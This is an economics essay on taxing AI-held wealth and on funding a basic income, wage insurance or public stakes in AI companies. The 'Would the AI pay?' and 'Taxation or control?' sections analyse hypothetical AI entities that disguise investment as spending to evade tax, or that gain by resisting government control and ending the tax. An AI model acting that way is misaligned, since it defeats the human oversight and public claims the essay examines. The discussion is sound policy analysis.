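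In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think corporate tax could be a starting point for taxing AI systems, because companies already pay tax although they aren't people. But today's corporate tax would miss most of the growth. Suppose an AI-run company has $10 billion left after its running costs and spends it all on new servers. If it can deduct the full cost at once, as US companies can, it has no taxable profit, and it can repeat this every year. Korinek and Lockwood therefore conclude that the tax would have to cover all the resources the AI accumulates.

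They would also tax rents at much higher rates, because that would not discourage investment. This argument is weaker here than in an ordinary economy, because the entity in their model reinvests the same fraction at any tax rate. The tax is limited instead by the fact that whatever people consume can't grow, whether it comes from rent or other income. Taking nearly all the rent would make sense if the government reinvested most of it.

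The government would also have to turn what it collects in tax into things that people can use. Output in the model is a single good that people can consume or the entity can reinvest, but a real AI-held economy might make mostly chips and power stations. The government could demand the tax in money and give the money to people. AI-run companies would then have to sell people food, housing and medicine to earn it back. As long as the companies had to pay the tax, it would restore some of the influence over production that people once got from wages.

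### Owners who already have enough

This situation can also arise while humans still control AI. Korinek and Lockwood consider a world in which a few people own almost everything and already consume as much as they want. Suppose Flora owns $1 trillion of AI companies that grow by 20 per cent a year, and she spends $1 billion a year on herself. A 100 per cent consumption tax would raise $1 billion from her, or half a per cent of her gains. A 4 per cent harvesting tax would raise about $48 billion. For a human owner, the harvesting tax is a wealth tax, which Norway and Switzerland already levy at much lower rates.

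A government or charity could also own the AI and run it for everyone's benefit. It would still have to choose between paying out and reinvesting and, using the same formula, it would pay out 4 per cent a year. The AI would no longer spend anything on its own goals, so each person would receive $5,000 in the first year and the capital would grow by 20 per cent a year. Thirty years later each person would receive about $1.2 million a year, compared with $335,000 if the AI spent 4 per cent a year on its own goals. That spending would therefore reduce people's consumption by more than two-thirds.

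### Would the AI pay?

The model assumes that officials can tell the entity's own spending from its investment. A giant computer that searches for prime numbers might count as spending, but the entity could later use it to design factories. If spending is tax-free, the entity has a reason to disguise investment as spending.

The entity also spends the same fraction on itself whatever the tax rate. A tax makes reinvestment less rewarding, which is a reason to spend more now, but it also leaves the entity poorer later, which is a reason to save. These effects cancel out under the preferences Korinek and Lockwood assume. An entity with other preferences might use up its resources before the government could take them.

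The most important assumption is that the entity pays in full every year and never resists, although it has a great deal to gain by resisting. In the example it is as patient as the people it supports, so the average year it cares about is also 24 years away. By then, a 4 per cent tax will have reduced its capital to 38 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. On the model's assumptions, the entity would therefore be better off ending the tax permanently, even if that immediately cost it 60 per cent of its capital. With an 11 per cent tax, it would be better off even if it lost 90 per cent. To enforce the tax, the government would need the power to seize nearly everything the entity owned, unless the entity paid because its makers had built it to obey the law.

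### Finding the taxpayer

A tax authority also has to know who owes the tax. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that prepares simple tax returns and could keep working if the record of its owner disappeared. Suppose it and an ordinary competitor each make $10 per return before tax. At a 21 per cent rate, the competitor pays $2.10 in tax, while the ownerless program pays nothing and can charge less. The economist Tyler Cowen warned in 2023 that people might renounce ownership of their AI and keep using it tax-free.

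Fagan would apply old rules of property law to give these programs owners. A program on a server that only one person or company uses would belong to that user. One hidden in a large cloud company's data centre would belong to whoever first accessed it and took control of it. Governments could offer bounties for capturing programs that nobody would otherwise want.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but people would own. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record. Each A-corp would sign its actions with a secret digital key, and anyone could check the signature against a national registry. The AI in charge could give a helper limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would eventually require AI agents to register before doing business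 and companies to check their registration, much as banks check customers' identities.

This would also let courts penalise AI agents directly. Almost any goal takes money and computing power, so an agent has a reason to avoid fines even if it doesn't care about the law. An A-corp would be liable for everything its helpers did in its name, so the AI in charge would share control only with systems whose goals it trusted. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that trusted the wrong systems to waste their resources and fail. The survivors would respond to penalties as a single agent would, however many copies and models they contained.

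A registry like this would give the tax authority a named taxpayer, a list of assets and a record of transactions. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could tax A-corps' assets and redistribute the money. But unlike the entity in the harvesting model, an A-corp has human owners who can take its profits or close it down. The registry would be more useful for preventing an AI-held economy than for taxing one. It would also leave a gap, because owners might reward their AI by letting it use some of the company's resources for its own goals. To close it, governments would have to tax those rewards much as they tax wages.

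*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) rejects legal personhood for machines. It proposes digital "passports" that record what AI agents do, and a ledger that divides the value of each task among labour, software, robots, data and capital. The companies that benefit would owe the tax. Such a division can be arbitrary. If a surgeon and a robot can perform a $10,000 operation only together, the whole $10,000 depends on each of them. A government that already knows which companies benefit could avoid this problem by taxing their total gains.

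Registration works only if sellers of computing power, banks and other businesses turn unregistered agents away. People could make sure of this in a partly automated economy, where they still run those businesses, but in an AI-held economy AI systems would run them. Arbel and colleagues argue that many A-corps would benefit from trade and a stable legal order, so they would have reason to restrain any A-corp that turned against that order. But A-corps could enforce contracts among themselves without enforcing a tax that funds payments to people.

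### Taxation or control?

Weinzierl sees little difficulty in taxing capital if people remain in charge of the AI. If they don't, he asks why the AI would "allow" them to tax it, and he doubts that taxation would mean much.

Critics quoted in *Dos Capital* have similar doubts about property. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, compares relying on legal ownership of it to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. A legal right to tax it would be no stronger. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* adds that enforcing property rights requires force and the ability to monitor activity. Tax officials who couldn't follow the entity's accounts couldn't tell whether it had paid 4 per cent or 0.4 per cent.

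Taxing Flora is mainly a fiscal problem. The government has to value her companies, choose a rate and make her pay, which it can do through the courts and police. Taxing AI agents that obey the law is also mainly a fiscal problem, once officials can identify them and see what they own. If an AI can refuse to pay, the problem is almost entirely one of control, and choosing between a 4 and an 11 per cent tax rate does nothing to solve it. A government would have to secure that control while people still owned most of the capital, because afterwards it would have little to threaten the AI with.

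## What can a basic income do?

As long as people control AI and can tax it, the government has to decide how to pay out the money. A basic income can give people influence over what gets produced, even if they don't have a job. If it left Ben, the poorer of the two patients in the first example, $12,000 a year better off, he would pay enough for the company to make his cure. A basic income therefore changes whose needs companies find it profitable to meet, but as the layoff model showed, it doesn't change how much they automate.

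### What it would cost

The United States had about 342 million people in July 2025 (Eye on Housing, *U.S. Population Growth Slows in 2025*, 2026). Its GDP was running at $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025 (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2026) and has since grown to roughly $33 trillion. In the latest reported quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent before adjusting for inflation (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

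Paying $1,000 a month to everyone, including children, would cost $4.1 trillion a year, or 12.4 per cent of GDP. Leaving out children would reduce the cost to about $3.2 trillion. The federal government collected $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026 and still ran a $2 trillion deficit, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

These are gross costs. The net cost is smaller because many people would pay much of the money back in tax. The table divides the population into five equal groups with made-up but plausible incomes averaging $60,000 a person. A 20 per cent tax on all income, on top of existing taxes, pays for the basic income.

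| Group | Income per person | New tax | Basic income | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | +$10,000 |
| Second | $25,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | +$7,000 |
| Middle | $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| Fourth | $65,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | −$1,000 |
| Richest fifth | $160,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 | −$20,000 |

The top two groups lose a total of $1.4 trillion, which goes to the other three. This net cost is 4.4 per cent of GDP, about a third of the gross cost.

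The government could produce the same incomes by sending people only the difference between their basic income and the tax that funds it. Someone in the middle group would receive $4,000 instead of getting $12,000 and paying $8,000 in tax. Government spending would look much smaller, but she would still keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar she earned. The net cost is a measure of how much money moves from richer to poorer people, and the tax rate is a measure of how much the policy discourages work.

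Scrapping other benefits would save money, but a pensioner who now gets $24,000 a year from the government would lose half of that if a $12,000 basic income replaced it.

The next table shows what happens if inflation-adjusted output doubles and either everyone's income doubles or the richest fifth gets the whole gain.

| Who gains from growth | Basic income | Tax rate | Gross cost, share of GDP | Net cost, share of GDP |
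|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $12,000 | 20% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Everyone | $12,000 | 10% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Everyone | $24,000 | 20% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Richest fifth | $12,000 | 10% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Richest fifth | $24,000 | 20% | 12.4% | 7.0% |

As the economy grows, a fixed payment becomes easier to afford, but the people who depend on it fall behind everyone else. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a payment fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests linking it to output or capital. Korinek and Juelfs would start with a small payment and link it to the part of national income that doesn't come from work. If output doubled while the labour share fell from 50 to 25 per cent, that part would triple, and so would the payment. People would get more support as wages became less important, without Congress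 voting for each increase.

An equal payment to everyone lowers the ratio of rich to poor incomes, which most people would call a reduction in inequality. If a $12,000 payment raises the poorest group's income from $10,000 to $22,000 and the richest group's from $160,000 to $172,000, the richest group goes from having 16 times as much as the poorest to about 8 times. *Redistributive Policies* describes the payment on its own as neutral for inequality because it leaves the dollar gap between any two people unchanged. The tax then narrows that gap.

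Korinek and Juelfs point out that a truly universal payment would go to everyone in the world. Paying each person $12,000 would take about four-fifths of world output, so for now a worldwide payment would have to be far smaller.

### What happened when people received cash

The non-profit OpenResearch ran the largest recent US trial, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In 2024 Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and that 2 percentage points fewer of them were in the labour force. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, a loss of 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They mostly used the time for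 leisure and did not find noticeably better jobs. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. This was about what they already got in unemployment benefit, but they no longer had to look for work and could keep the money if they found a job. The experiment therefore tested removing conditions more than giving people extra cash. In the second year recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group, though a change in the benefit rules that year may explain some of the difference. Recipients also rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the control group, but this result is less reliable because fewer than a third of each group answered the survey.

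The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in Kenya. Every adult in 44 villages receives about 75 cents a day for 12 years. In 80 other villages the payments lasted two years, in 71 villages people received about $500 at once, and 100 villages received nothing. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients were not working less overall, but many had moved from paid jobs to running their own businesses. The lump sum and the promise of 12 years of payments helped people start businesses more than the two-year payments did. People seem to use a payment differently if they expect it to last, so a three-year trial may be a poor guide to a permanent policy.

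Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost all its residents since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend. They found no fall in employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Residents spend much of the money locally, which creates jobs and may offset some people's choice to work less.

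These results are good evidence that modest payments don't make most people stop working. They don't show what would happen if a government taxed everyone to fund the payments, because the money came from donors, oil or an existing benefit budget. The US trial was also far too small to affect local wages or rents. And because all the recipients lived in economies where they could add wages to the payment, the trials can't show how people would live for decades on a basic income alone. The trials are most informative about whether people would work less, which would hardly matter in a post-labour economy.

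### Could AI profits pay for it?

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI would have to become for its profits alone to fund $12,000 a year for every US adult, a total equal to 11 per cent of GDP in 2024. The model assumes that AI gets better at the tasks machines can already do but doesn't take on new ones. AI would need to reach about 5.6 times today's productivity on those tasks if the government collected about 15 per cent of AI profits, or 3.2 times if it collected a third.

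With Nayebi's other US figures, the required productivity is roughly

*γ = 3.67 S^0.66*,

where *S* is the income that AI has to earn, as a share of GDP. To find *S*, divide the cost of the payment, *b*, by the fraction of AI income that reaches the government:

*S = b / (Θ(1 − c))*.

Here *c* is the fraction of AI income that goes on running costs, and *Θ* is the fraction of the rest that the government collects. Nayebi sets *c* at 60 per cent and *Θ* at 14.5 per cent, so the government gets $5.80 from every $100 of AI income. For the government to raise 11 per cent of GDP at that rate, AI income would have to be 190 per cent of GDP.

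That is impossible because AI's income in the model is part of GDP, so even better AI could not reach the figure of 5.6. At the present tax rate and with such high running costs, AI profits alone could never fund this payment.

If the government collects a third of the profits, it gets $13.20 from every $100 of AI revenue, and that revenue would have to reach 83 per cent of GDP to fund the basic income. This is possible only in something close to a post-labour economy. If running costs fell from 60 to 20 per cent of revenue, the required share would drop to 42 per cent of GDP. A smaller payment of about $5,500 per adult would require 38 per cent even at the higher running costs.

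Nayebi finds that monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund, because monopolies make larger profits that can be taxed. He doesn't recommend monopoly, since customers would pay higher prices and depend on a few suppliers.

### What workers would vote for

*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2024) models a country where workers own no capital but are the majority, and choose taxes purely in their own interest. They tax capital income at about 45 per cent and wages at less than 10 per cent, and part of the revenue pays them a basic income. Automation then gradually reduces labour's share of income from 60 to 50 per cent, while output eventually doubles and wages rise by 69 per cent.

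As automation spreads, the workers cut taxes on capital for a while and accept a smaller basic income. Owners then invest faster, so wages rise sooner. The table compares this policy with leaving tax rates alone. Gains are measured as the equivalent permanent percentage rise in consumption.

| Policy during automation | Workers' gain | Owners' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tax rates | 25.5% | 44.2% |
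| Rates that are best for workers | 26.2% | 65.8% |
| Difference | 0.7 points | 21.6 points |

Workers' 0.7-point gain comes from adjusting taxes during the transition, not from having a basic income, which they receive under both policies. The gain is small because smaller payments now cancel most of the benefit of higher wages later. Owners get lower taxes now and more capital later. If workers kept taxes fixed, they would lose almost nothing but owners would lose a lot, so owners have far more reason to lobby for the tax cut.

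Atolia and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why many technology entrepreneurs like basic income. But the argument for cutting taxes on capital depends on investment raising wages. In a post-labour economy, workers would have no wages, so they could gain from lower capital taxes only through larger payments later.

### Should people have to work for it?

Some proposals would pay only people who work, train or do something useful for their community. Korinek and Juelfs argue that payments shouldn't carry this condition once machines can do most jobs more cheaply than people. Suppose a night guard earns $80 a shift but wouldn't work for less than $100 if he weren't short of money. With a basic income, he would quit. Society would lose work worth $80 but he would gain time worth $100 to him, so requiring him to work would waste $20 a shift.

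The argument is weaker while governments fund the payment by taxing wages, because the tax can also make people give up work that is worth more than their free time. This objection mostly disappears in a post-labour economy.

Some jobs may still be worth encouraging for their wider benefits, but Korinek and Juelfs doubt that people would agree on which ones. They also don't want one group to impose its view of a good life on another. They discuss penalizing companies that don't hire a certain number of workers for every million dollars of profit. Companies would then have a reason to offer pleasant jobs, since they would mainly be paying people to turn up.

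For today's economy, Korinek and Juelfs prefer benefits targeted at people with low incomes. Targeting becomes less useful if nearly everyone needs support. It also becomes harder, because officials can check wages more easily than income from capital.

### When cash can't buy enough

A basic income works well for goods and services that businesses can supply more of. If people in poor districts can afford dentists, dentists can open practices there. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households in rural Kenya. The money amounted to about 15 per cent of the local economy, yet prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent, partly because shops and workshops had spare capacity.

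A basic income does less to help households buy land and, for a time, electricity, because the supply can't grow to meet demand. Suppose a region can supply 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and households and AI companies each spend $1 billion on it. The price is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each group gets half. If AI companies raise their spending to $9 billion, the price rises to $1 and households get only a tenth of the power. Even if a basic income then doubled household spending on electricity, households would get only 18 per cent. New power stations could eventually increase the supply of electricity, but the amount of land in the middle of a city is fixed.

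Cheaper goods can also push up the price of scarce ones. Suppose tenants spend $600 a week on machine-made goods and $400 on rent, and the number of homes is fixed. More efficient machines then halve the price of those goods. If tenants buy the same amount as before, they have $300 left over, and competition for homes can raise rents to $700. If they buy twice as much instead, they have nothing extra to spend on rent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) gives the general condition that rents on scarce things rise only if automation still frees up resources after people have bought more of what became cheap. It concludes that who benefits depends on ownership of scarce assets as well as on income.

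A basic income funded by a tax on land would rise with land prices, which would protect tenants better than a fixed payment. Governments could also reserve some power or housing for households. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI companies should cover the increases in electricity prices that their data centres cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so.

### What a job gives besides money

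Losing a job often harms people in ways that money doesn't fully repair. Korinek and Juelfs cite Jennie Brand's survey of research, which links job loss to worse health, social withdrawal, family breakdown and poorer school results for the workers' children. Some of this harm comes from losing income, so the findings don't show how much a basic income would help.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and income in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received a weekly payment, and others earned about the same amount by working. Work improved mental well-being far more than cash alone, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees had few other ways to spend their time, so work may have meant more to them than it would to people with more freedom.

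Retirement is a more hopeful comparison. Korinek and Juelfs note that retired people are on average happier and more satisfied than before they stopped working, although they too no longer have jobs. They have other people to share their free time with, and society thinks they have earned that time. A 30-year-old who can't find work today has neither advantage. But if nearly everyone stopped working, living without a job might carry less shame, and people could build new customs and institutions around it. This might take a generation, and in the meantime Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for people who want them.

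### Who supports a basic income in 2026?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that finding meaning, purpose and agency matters even more than providing for people financially. He is optimistic that people can find them, since people still devote their lives to chess although machines play better. He doesn't think policy can solve this problem directly, but he thinks it can give people more time to adapt by slowing job losses and supporting those affected.

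The first proposals from Anthropic's CEO are better data on AI and jobs, and incentives to keep people in work, such as training grants and tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs. He proposes long-term income support, such as a basic income, only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains could pay for it. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) opens by saying that he called on governments to tax AI companies to fund a basic income, and mentions the condition about labour demand only later.

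Anthropic (2026) is more cautious in its *Economic Policy Framework*, which groups its proposals by unemployment level: about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and above historical peaks. Basic income appears only at the highest level, as one of several ideas that the company is "not yet ready to advocate". US unemployment is still below the lowest level, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant impact from AI in the United States so far.

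Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and thinks people won't need to save, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). He doesn't explain who would pay for it. Altman, who helped to finance the US trial, said in May that he no longer thinks cash alone is enough. He now favours giving people a stake in AI.

### The case for wage insurance

Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at Brookings, rejects going straight to a basic income. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she asks why anyone would still police the streets or staff hospitals if everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's salary. The country also couldn't afford it, since paying $150,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost $40 trillion, more than GDP. Her objection applies to a much larger basic income than most supporters propose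 today, because a payment of $12,000 would leave most people with a strong reason to work. But a basic income the country could afford would replace only a small part of a highly paid worker's lost salary.

Kinder would help displaced workers directly, for example with wage insurance for older people. Suppose a software tester loses a $90,000 job and finds one that pays $60,000. Insurance that covered half the gap would pay her $15,000 a year for a limited time. Covering a million people like her would cost $15 billion a year, about 1 per cent of the net cost of the basic income. She would also have a reason to take the new job quickly, because the insurance pays only people who are working.

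A US wage insurance program for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade got people back to work sooner. According to a study by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, it paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Anthropic cites this study in support of wage insurance but adds that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Wage insurance is the better policy while displaced workers can find other jobs. If the tester's next job paid only $20,000, she would need $35,000 a year, and if she found no job, wage insurance would pay her nothing. Anthropic warns that some policies for a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, because they make income depend more on employment when it needs to depend on it less. A government could start with wage insurance and a very small basic income, then shift money to the basic income if displaced workers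 stopped finding jobs. It would need to set up the payment system early, since many US states took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

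## Should people receive payments or own the capital?

With a basic income, people depend on the government to collect the money and pay it out every year. They could instead own part of the capital and receive some of its profits directly. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue for giving everyone an ownership stake in AI. In one form of universal basic capital that Epoch AI describes, each person has an account with shares in an index fund, which owns a small part of many companies. Alternatively, the government could hold the shares for everyone in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

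Companies can also sign a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 and suggested that the threshold might be 1 per cent of world output. That would now be about $1.2 trillion a year, several times the highest annual profit any company has ever made. Signing costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay. But the threshold applies to each company separately, so ten companies that each earned $1 trillion would owe nothing.

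Companies can also renegotiate such promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and allowed it.

### Which capital would earn the income?

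A stake is worth having only if it is in something that earns income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 survey by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, divides production into equipment, including chips and robots, and the thinking that directs it, which either people or AI software can do. Output requires both, as a taxi ride requires a car and a driver. If a town has 100 taxis and 20 drivers, another driver adds rides but another taxi doesn't, so drivers can demand most of the fares. If it has 1,000 drivers for those 100 taxis, the taxi owners can demand most of the fares.

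The survey considers three scenarios. If AI remains a tool, people still have to do the thinking, so they stay scarce and well paid. If AI can do some essential tasks alone, its owners may earn a lot for a time, but people move to the remaining tasks, which then limit output. In both cases, wages remain a stable share of income in the long run. If AI can do every essential task, companies can copy the software onto every chip and robot they have. The equipment then limits output, and its share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

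A simple case of the survey's production function shows why. Suppose *K* units of equipment and *S* units of thinking produce

*Y = 2KS / (K + S)*.

In a competitive market, equipment owners receive a share *S/(K + S)* of the income. In the table, equipment is fixed at one unit and AI is assumed to do all the thinking.

| Units of thinking | Output | Equipment's share | Software's income | Revenue from a 10% tax on software, as a share of output |
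|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 9 | 1.80 | 90% | 0.18 | 1% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.1% |

This is why Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to do little after full automation. They think it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. Real token taxes may stay effective for longer than the model implies. The price of a token includes the cost of the chip that produced it, so a percentage tax on token sales would reach some of the income that the model assigns to equipment.

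The survey concludes that only policies aimed at equipment can reduce inequality substantially and permanently. Universal basic capital does this by spreading ownership. A basic income can do it too if a tax on capital pays for it and the payment grows with capital income. But the tax leaves ownership concentrated, and the owners have reason to hide their profits and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly. Governments could make hiding profits harder by selling permits to build robots and chips, because companies would have to pay before they made any.

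Ownership is very unequal today. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, the survey gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

The survey leaves out several things that could change where income goes. A company with a monopoly on the best software could limit the number of copies and keep its price high. The model also omits land and energy, which could both become scarcer than chips. The result requires software to keep growing more abundant relative to equipment. If the two grew at the same rate in the long run, as the survey assumes at one point, their shares of income would stop changing. The analysis also assumes that AI doesn't seize the capital. If it does, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant".

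### A tax that pays like a shareholding

With a cash-flow tax, a government can earn what a shareholder earns without owning any shares. Suppose a company invests $100 million in a data centre that is equally likely to return $180 million or $40 million. If the tax rate is 30 per cent, the government covers $30 million of the cost, through a deduction or a refund, and later takes 30 per cent of whatever the data centre brings in.

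If the government bought 30 per cent of the project instead, it would also pay $30 million now and receive 30 per cent of the proceeds. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.

| | Project succeeds | Project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain or loss | +80 | −60 |
| Government's part with the tax | +24 | −18 |
| Government's part with the shares | +24 | −18 |
| Private owners' part in either case | +56 | −42 |

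The refund for losses is essential. If the company could only deduct a loss from later profits, and never made any, its owners would gain $56 million from success but lose $60 million from failure. On average they would lose $2 million, so they would abandon a project that makes $10 million on average before tax.

Norway taxes oil companies in much this way. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct investment immediately under the country's special petroleum tax, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. EY (2021) gives the rate as 71.8 per cent. Under the Norwegian government's *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system*, the state pays companies the tax value of their losses the following year. A new company that spends 100 million kroner on a well and finds nothing would therefore get 71.8 million back.

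Norway also owns parts of its oil and gas fields directly, paying its share of the costs and receiving its share of the income. Petoro, the state company that manages these holdings, passed on 528 billion kroner to the state in 2022, five times as much as in a normal year, because energy prices were high.

The tax and the shareholding match only if the government shares the cost of the investment. If it introduced the tax after the company had built the data centre, it would collect 30 per cent of the proceeds without having paid any of the building cost. For the owners, that would be like handing over 30 per cent of their shares for nothing. They couldn't avoid the loss by investing less, because they had already invested, but they might invest less in future if they expected another such tax.

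### Where shares and taxes differ

Ordinary shares give a government votes in a company, which a tax does not. A government that wants only the money can take non-voting shares. One that wants to influence companies can also regulate them, and regulation can apply to every company, not just those it owns shares in.

Shares can also raise money sooner than a cash-flow tax. A government that receives shares can sell some immediately, even if the company has never made a profit. A cash-flow tax may cost the government money for years while companies spend more than they take in. If an AI company took in $20 billion and spent $50 billion, a 30 per cent tax would require the government to pay it $9 billion that year. Voters who wanted to tax AI companies might find that hard to accept.

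The cash-flow tax also commits the government to sharing the cost of every future investment. A shareholder can decline to invest more, although its stake shrinks if others buy new shares. The most a shareholder can lose is what it has already invested.

A tax is the easiest to undo, because legislators can cut the rate in a single budget. They would have to sell a wealth fund's shares or give them away to undo it. People would notice, but a government short of money might sell anyway, and its successors would have to buy the shares back at the market price. Shares in people's own accounts are harder for a government to take, because courts in many countries require it to compensate owners for seized property.

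### How Norway and Alaska protect their funds

Norway puts the state's net cash flow from petroleum into the Government Pension Fund Global, according to the Norwegian government's *Overview of the tax system*. The fund, worth roughly $2 trillion, invests only abroad. It holds bonds, property, and shares in thousands of companies, and it generally can't own more than 10 per cent of a listed company's voting shares. These limits make it hard for a Norwegian politician to use the fund to help a favoured local business.

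Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule to spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. They now estimate this return at 3 per cent a year, or about $60 billion. The money helps pay for public services, and residents receive no dividend. The rule is a political agreement, so a majority in parliament could abandon it.

Alaska's Permanent Fund has stronger legal protection. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of the royalties and similar income from oil and minerals to go into it. The state can invest this money but can't spend it unless voters agree to change the constitution. However, the constitution doesn't protect the yearly dividend, which comes from the fund's earnings. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid. The state's supreme court ruled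 the next year that the formula didn't guarantee the payment.

Both funds began with natural resources that the state already controlled. A government that wants a share of existing AI companies has to buy it, take it or persuade the companies to give it.

### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth (NOTUS, *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*) and could invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI. The Decoder notes that the paper didn't say how to finance the fund. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

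Sam Altman and other executives have since suggested a more definite version, in which leading AI companies would each give 5 per cent of their shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to TechSpot. President Trump also wants the government to own part of these companies. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reported that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supports a wealth fund, while his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put the shares into Trump Accounts. These are investment accounts for children, who generally can't withdraw the money before they turn 18. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also favours a public stake (Cooper, 2026, *Newsom calls for a national billionaires' tax*).

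Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their stock, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). They would pay in newly issued shares, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. Each existing share would then represent half as much of the company. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

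Taking shares lets the government benefit from companies that investors value highly but that have little profit to tax. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) also argues that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner. The tax would cost the government nothing up front, whereas the Trump administration used public money to buy stakes in more than twenty companies, as LPE Project points out. But it would take half of existing shareholders' wealth in the taxed companies, including savings held through pension funds.

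Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give each person more than $1,000. The table compares this with smaller stakes, using TechSpot's figure of $852 billion for OpenAI's valuation.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $6 |
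| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's plan | $700 billion | $102 |
| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's plan | $7 trillion | $1,023 |

Even the largest payment is less than a tenth of the $12,000 basic income discussed earlier. The fund might also have to sell shares to pay this, because many fast-growing companies pay small dividends or none. If it sold 5 per cent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to 30 per cent within ten years. The LPE Project is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that such a large fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence.

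### The risk of owning only AI companies

Sanders's announcement also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government wouldn't owe anyone money, but the fund would lose value and people's payments would shrink. The main US index of chip companies fell by more than a third in 2022. If the fund's shares fell by even a quarter, it would lose $1.75 trillion, and the yearly payment would drop from $1,023 to $767.

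A fund with only a tenth of its money in such shares would lose 2.5 per cent if its other investments held their value. A government can also smooth the payments. Alaska bases withdrawals from its fund on the fund's average value over five years, so a 25 per cent fall in one of those years reduces the withdrawal by about 5 per cent.

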